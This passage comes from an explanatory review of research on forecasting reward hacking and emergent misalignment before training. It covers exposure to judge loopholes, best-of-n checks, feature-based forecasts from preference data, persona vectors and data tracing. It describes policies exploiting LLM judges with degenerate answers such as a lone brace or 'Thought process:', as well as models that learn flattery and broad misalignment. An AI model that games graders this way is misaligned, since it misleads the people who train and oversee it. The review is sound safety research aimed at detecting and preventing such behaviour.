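Lamparth and colleagues then added a length penalty, a common fix. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. They call this reward bias substitution, and they think it happens because a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. The penalty might have removed hedges even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged answers equally, though, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

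The closest test of a prediction made before training comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They used language models as judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the reference solution and mark it right or wrong. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns of this kind, and how often the starting policy produced them. They multiplied the two rates by the number of answers per training step to get what they call exposure:

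exposure = answers per step × rate of production × rate of acceptance

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 5.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 0.7 times per step, although it exposes the worse flaw in the judge.

Without intervention, the policy almost never produced these patterns, which appeared in 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Control runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on data containing the patterns at various rates. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of 36 main runs. The first pattern to become established had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest rate of production in two.

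The researchers also recorded predictions in advance and tested them in further runs. When they planted only two patterns, exposure correctly predicted which would take hold first in all six runs. In four of these, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other, but the policy produced it at least 3.6 times as often. When they blocked one pattern by rule, exposure correctly predicted which would take hold next in three of four runs.

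A judge's accuracy on an ordinary test was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% and its base model scored 93.3%, but on hard problems, policies exploited the judge in all three runs and the base model in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of eight, an exploit gets a training weight of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer, but about 0.35 if it is one of seven. A designer who checks a reward model on easy prompts could therefore miss an exploit that would appear in the full run.

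Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the four runs where the pattern that lost at first had the higher acceptance rate, that pattern later took over. The experiments also used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters and patterns the researchers already knew. A reward model gives graded scores instead of accept-or-reject verdicts, so a designer would have to replace the acceptance rate with the score each pattern gains, and nobody seems to have tested this.

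*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports the idea that a policy's abilities limit what it exploits. Its experiments used judges with planted biases. Policies exploited most of the biases rapidly once they began, but were slower to exploit one that rewarded a strict format. In a test of how well the policy could produce each pattern, it met the format requirement only 66% of the time but had high success rates for favoured words, tone and self-praise.

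### Choosing the best of n samples

Full optimization takes a lot of compute, but a designer can imitate some of its effect without training by using best-of-n sampling. The starting policy writes n answers to each prompt, and the designer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Optimization would probably first strengthen the features that are more common among the kept answers than among all the answers.

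The check can miss rare flaws, just as a handful of pilots can miss a rare proxy. Suppose answers with a certain flaw always get the top score, and the check picks the highest-scoring of 64 samples. The picked answer will have the flaw about 47% of the time if 1% of all answers contain it, but only 0.6% of the time if 0.01% do. Longer training can still find the rare flaw, because each reward makes the flaw more common.

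Best-of-n sampling can also reveal a problem that arises only when a reward model is paired with a particular policy. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a policy's answers were better when they contained a particular bias, such as a favoured keyword. Four reward models without that keyword bias, including SARM, still gave the biased answers higher average scores because those answers were better. An inspector looking for a keyword feature in these reward models would have found nothing wrong.

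The method is especially useful for checking corrections to reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimization compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

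The projection that Fein's team used did better. With 64 samples per prompt, it reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the quality of the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of inspected answers can certify a repair in general, even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the inspected answers the same and changes only the starting policy. The same repair can succeed, shift the pressure to another bias, or remove something useful, depending on that policy. They recommend running best-of-n sampling or a short optimization with at least two starting policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on repairs they surveyed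 reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

Even a list of flaws from a real optimization run may not be enough to fix a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of exploits that a policy had found. When a policy trained against the retrained model, its reward kept rising while its scores on a separate test rose and then fell. Most of its exploits were different from the first set.

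## Forecasting learned behaviours from training data

A designer can look for proxies in preference data before training a reward model or a policy on them. Instead of training a pilot, the designer runs an existing model over the data and checks which of the model's features distinguish the answers that training will reinforce. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in a realistic training run. They predicted common changes accurately and rare ones less accurately, and mostly failed to prevent the rare behaviours they had predicted.

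### From preference pairs to hypotheses

Bhalla and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, that they had already fine-tuned to imitate example answers. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The pairs came from Dolci, a public dataset from Ai2. Before DPO, they ran the model on 259,842 pairs and recorded which of about 65,000 sparse autoencoder features were active in each answer.

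Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers formed 814 groups of features that tend to be active together. They also sorted the answer pairs into 512 topics by which groups were active in either answer. They ignored which answer was preferred when sorting, because otherwise a difference between preferred and rejected answers within a topic might only reflect the sorting.

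In each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one. It counts as −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The average over a group's features is the group's score u for that pair. The researchers then computed

Δ = (average u within a topic) − (average u in all other topics)

Suppose a group has ten features. In a typical pair about medical advice, four of them pass the threshold only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, so u = (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If u averages 0.1 in pairs about other topics, Δ is 0.2. Subtracting that average matters because preferred answers may be longer on every topic, which would activate more features of all kinds.

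The researchers kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data and ranked them by size. A language model labelled the clusters, which turned each result into a hypothesis about what DPO would teach.

A second version of the analysis compares the preferred and rejected answers to prompts that share certain features. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones, while an average over all the data might show only that preferred answers contain more refusals.

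### What the training run confirmed

The researchers then trained the model on the pairs for one epoch and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed (R² = 0.9) in the version that starts from answers, and 58% in the version that starts from prompts. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

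The 90% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the prompts came from the same dataset and the researchers measured the changes with the same features they had used for the predictions. The result shows that differences between preferred and rejected answers carried over into the model's own answers, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

Separate behavioural tests provide better evidence for the labels. The analysis had found preferred answers in Dolci that comply with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard safety tests. The version that starts from prompts produced four more unusual predictions:

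- flattering users who ask about speculative physics
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognizing which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links to answers on sensitive subjects

All four behaviours increased after DPO, and almost all the links were invented. The researchers chose these behaviours as some of their most striking examples, so the results do not show what share of all the hypotheses would hold. The physics result did not extend to sycophancy in general. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and its scores on general sycophancy tests changed only slightly.

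### Changing the learning signal

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop the model from learning an unwanted concept. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here, s measures how strongly answer y to prompt x expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, which reduces the training pressure on the model to learn the concept. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves that request out after training. Filtering removes words or whole examples that express the concept.

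To check that these methods can work, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence or constant mentions of goblins in about 5% of the training examples. All four methods reduced the planted traits, though filtering out words was less reliable for broad traits such as formality.

The side effects were clearer with formatting that the model had learned from the original data. When the researchers targeted one of five habits, such as bold text or emojis, the others usually declined too. A linear probe trained to detect one habit often detected decorated text in general. Sparse features were more precise but reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because the autoencoder had split a habit such as bold text into several features and the researchers had not used all of them.

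The researchers ran the safety tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently produced many refusals of harmful requests and few of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering on the preferred answers made the model less responsive to the refusal direction, possibly because the model learned to bypass the intervention during training. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

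The four rare behaviours were harder to prevent. The best method for each reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. Even after the researchers removed the questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, the model became somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found many more such examples in data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. Other DPO examples may have strengthened a tendency the model already had, so a designer should examine the data from every stage.

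Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of these failures to their methods' assumption that the reward is a sum of independent terms, one for each concept. Flattery in answers about physics, for example, is not independent of flattery elsewhere or of ordinary politeness.

### Training a small adapter

A designer can also train a small part of the model on the planned data, a compromise between reading the data and training a full pilot. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models and trained only an adapter, a single layer that strengthens or weakens sparse features. They then switched off the adapter's changes to features related to either style or "alignment", a category that includes honesty, safety and ethics. The table shows the resulting loss on the preference data (lower is better).

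| Preference loss | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Per feature, changes to style mattered about 37 times as much as changes to alignment in the smaller model and about six times as much in the larger one. The adapters had apparently learned to use presentation as a proxy for quality.

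However, an adapter may not learn what a full run would. In the larger model, the adapter reduced the score on a school mathematics test from 75.7% to zero, while a fully fine-tuned version of the same model scored 77.8%. A designer would need more evidence that the full run would learn the same preference for style.

### Persona features as warning signs

Training data can also change a model's general character. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice can lead to emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ranked 2.1 million sparse features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top-ranked features to see which ones caused misalignment.

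One of these features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their experiments.

The feature's activation also rose before misalignment appeared. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But these measurements come from models that had already been fine-tuned, so a designer would have to train at least a short pilot to get them.

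The researchers also knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm-related features were still among the top 100. An inspector reading that list might have noticed them, but the list does not show which features affect behaviour.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar measurement with a persona vector for "evil". The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along this vector, the more strongly the model expressed the trait. This measurement also requires a fine-tuned model.

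In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to score data before training. These vectors contrast a model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait with its activations when it is prompted to suppress that trait, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. An existing model can often provide such vectors, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable ones very early in pretraining.

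The researcher then runs the existing model over the planned data and measures how far its average activation lies along the vector. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (2, 1) for the planned data and (1, 1) for a comparison dataset, the projections are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the planned data score 0.6 higher on the trait.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores predict misalignment. They fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Within each subject, the more wrong the answers were, the higher the data scored on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The share of misaligned answers after training also rose, from 4% to over 60% for mathematics. The scores therefore ranked the datasets within a subject roughly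 by how much misalignment they produced.

The probability that the original model gave to the wrong answers also helped to predict the outcome. The lower it was before training, the more misaligned the model became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and 0.7 on another.

Persona scores failed to predict which dataset would cause more misalignment in a harder test, where both datasets in each pair asserted the same false fact. For the first dataset, the researchers told a model to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent story in which the fact was true. They removed both prompts before fine-tuning. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar persona scores. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, although they caught most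 examples of openly harmful advice.

Misalignment did correlate with how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training on the false one. For the first kind of dataset, the correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. A designer can measure the strength of this representation only after training a model, so a pilot could have revealed a difference that the persona scores missed.

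### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Murray and colleagues' tool TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) works backward from a bad answer, searching for the training examples that caused it. They applied it to Tülu 3, which was fine-tuned on about 940,000 examples.

First, a language model describes every training prompt and every training answer with ten short attributes each, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. It then traces a bad answer in four steps:

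1. One language model lists the answer's attributes without knowing what was wrong with it, and another picks those most responsible for the problem.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes occur most often in the matching examples.
4. Of the attributes in the prompt that produced the bad answer, it selects the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

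For example, Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2, its developer, had made other companies' models. TURF identified the trigger as a question about who created an AI model, with a count of 212 out of 1,000. Only 220 training prompts concern the model's identity, so 212 is a large share of the relevant data.

A high count shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also changed the training data. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a user asked for the date of the invention. They traced this error to about 250 training examples that reject false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. These examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes.

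The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about true inventions. Removing the examples or adding questions about true inventions reduced the wrong denials, while the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. Leaving out the larger set also reduced wrong denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

A cleaner test involved a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of the examples with this structure ended the same way. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it. When models were trained on examples with the phrase, adding more examples without it made them use the phrase less often.

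These experiments show that particular examples caused the habits, which the correlations in Dolci alone could not show. TURF needs a bad answer to start from, so it cannot replace a pilot, but it could help a designer correct the data after a pilot reveals a problem. A small model may be enough for this, since all three sizes of Tülu 3 learned the patterns that Murray and colleagues compared across them.

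TURF also covers only data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training stages strengthened some of the habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

### Comparing forecasts with pilots

Running an existing model over a dataset takes less compute than training the model on it. In the Dolci experiment, the saving was probably modest because the researchers also trained an autoencoder on 750 million tokens, and the DPO run was only one pass through the preference data. A designer saves more by reusing the autoencoder on many datasets. However, reinforcement learning often has no complete dataset to examine beforehand, because the agent produces much of its training data as it acts.

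In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted misbehaviour from training data by having a language model examine a dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure occurs in general and how prone the target model already is to it. For five models stronger than any used to develop the method, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best language model asked directly. They also beat a simple forecaster based on how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data, which is close to using a set of small pilots.

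This result favours reading the data, but the method still depended on earlier training runs, because Chen and colleagues fitted the statistical model to results from 12 weaker models. They also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Removing suspicious examples from a real dataset usually improved the answers, but it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversations.

Small pilots can miss effects that depend on size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so a pilot stopped early could miss the problem even at full size. A forecast based only on the data could make the opposite mistake and predict misalignment in all 12 models. The size at which the problem appears varies with the data and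 the training method, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced severe misalignment in a model with 27 billion parameters.

Forecasts from features are also limited to concepts that the existing model represents and the autoencoder has captured. The autoencoder in the Dolci study explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations on that data, so the analysis could have missed a proxy represented in the remaining 17%. An agent trained from scratch has no earlier version for a designer to take features from, though a general image model might capture some regularities in the agent's levels.

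Training can also change how a model uses its existing features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports on a small Gemma model that learned a reasoning task from 2,000 examples. In a late layer, its activations remained very similar to the originals (cosine similarity 0.96), but the similarity of its sparse features fell to 0.56. Some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. A list of features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers may therefore omit some of what training will change.

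Even a complete list would not show which of two correlated features a model will learn. Suppose every preferred answer contains a table and cites a source, while no rejected answer does either. Both features then have the same score in every pair and the same Δ in every topic, like the coin and the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. Testing a pilot on prompts that separate the features could show which one it had learned, though another random seed might produce a different result. If the designer adds pairs in which the preferred answer cites a source and the rejected one contains a table, the data will favour sources over tables.
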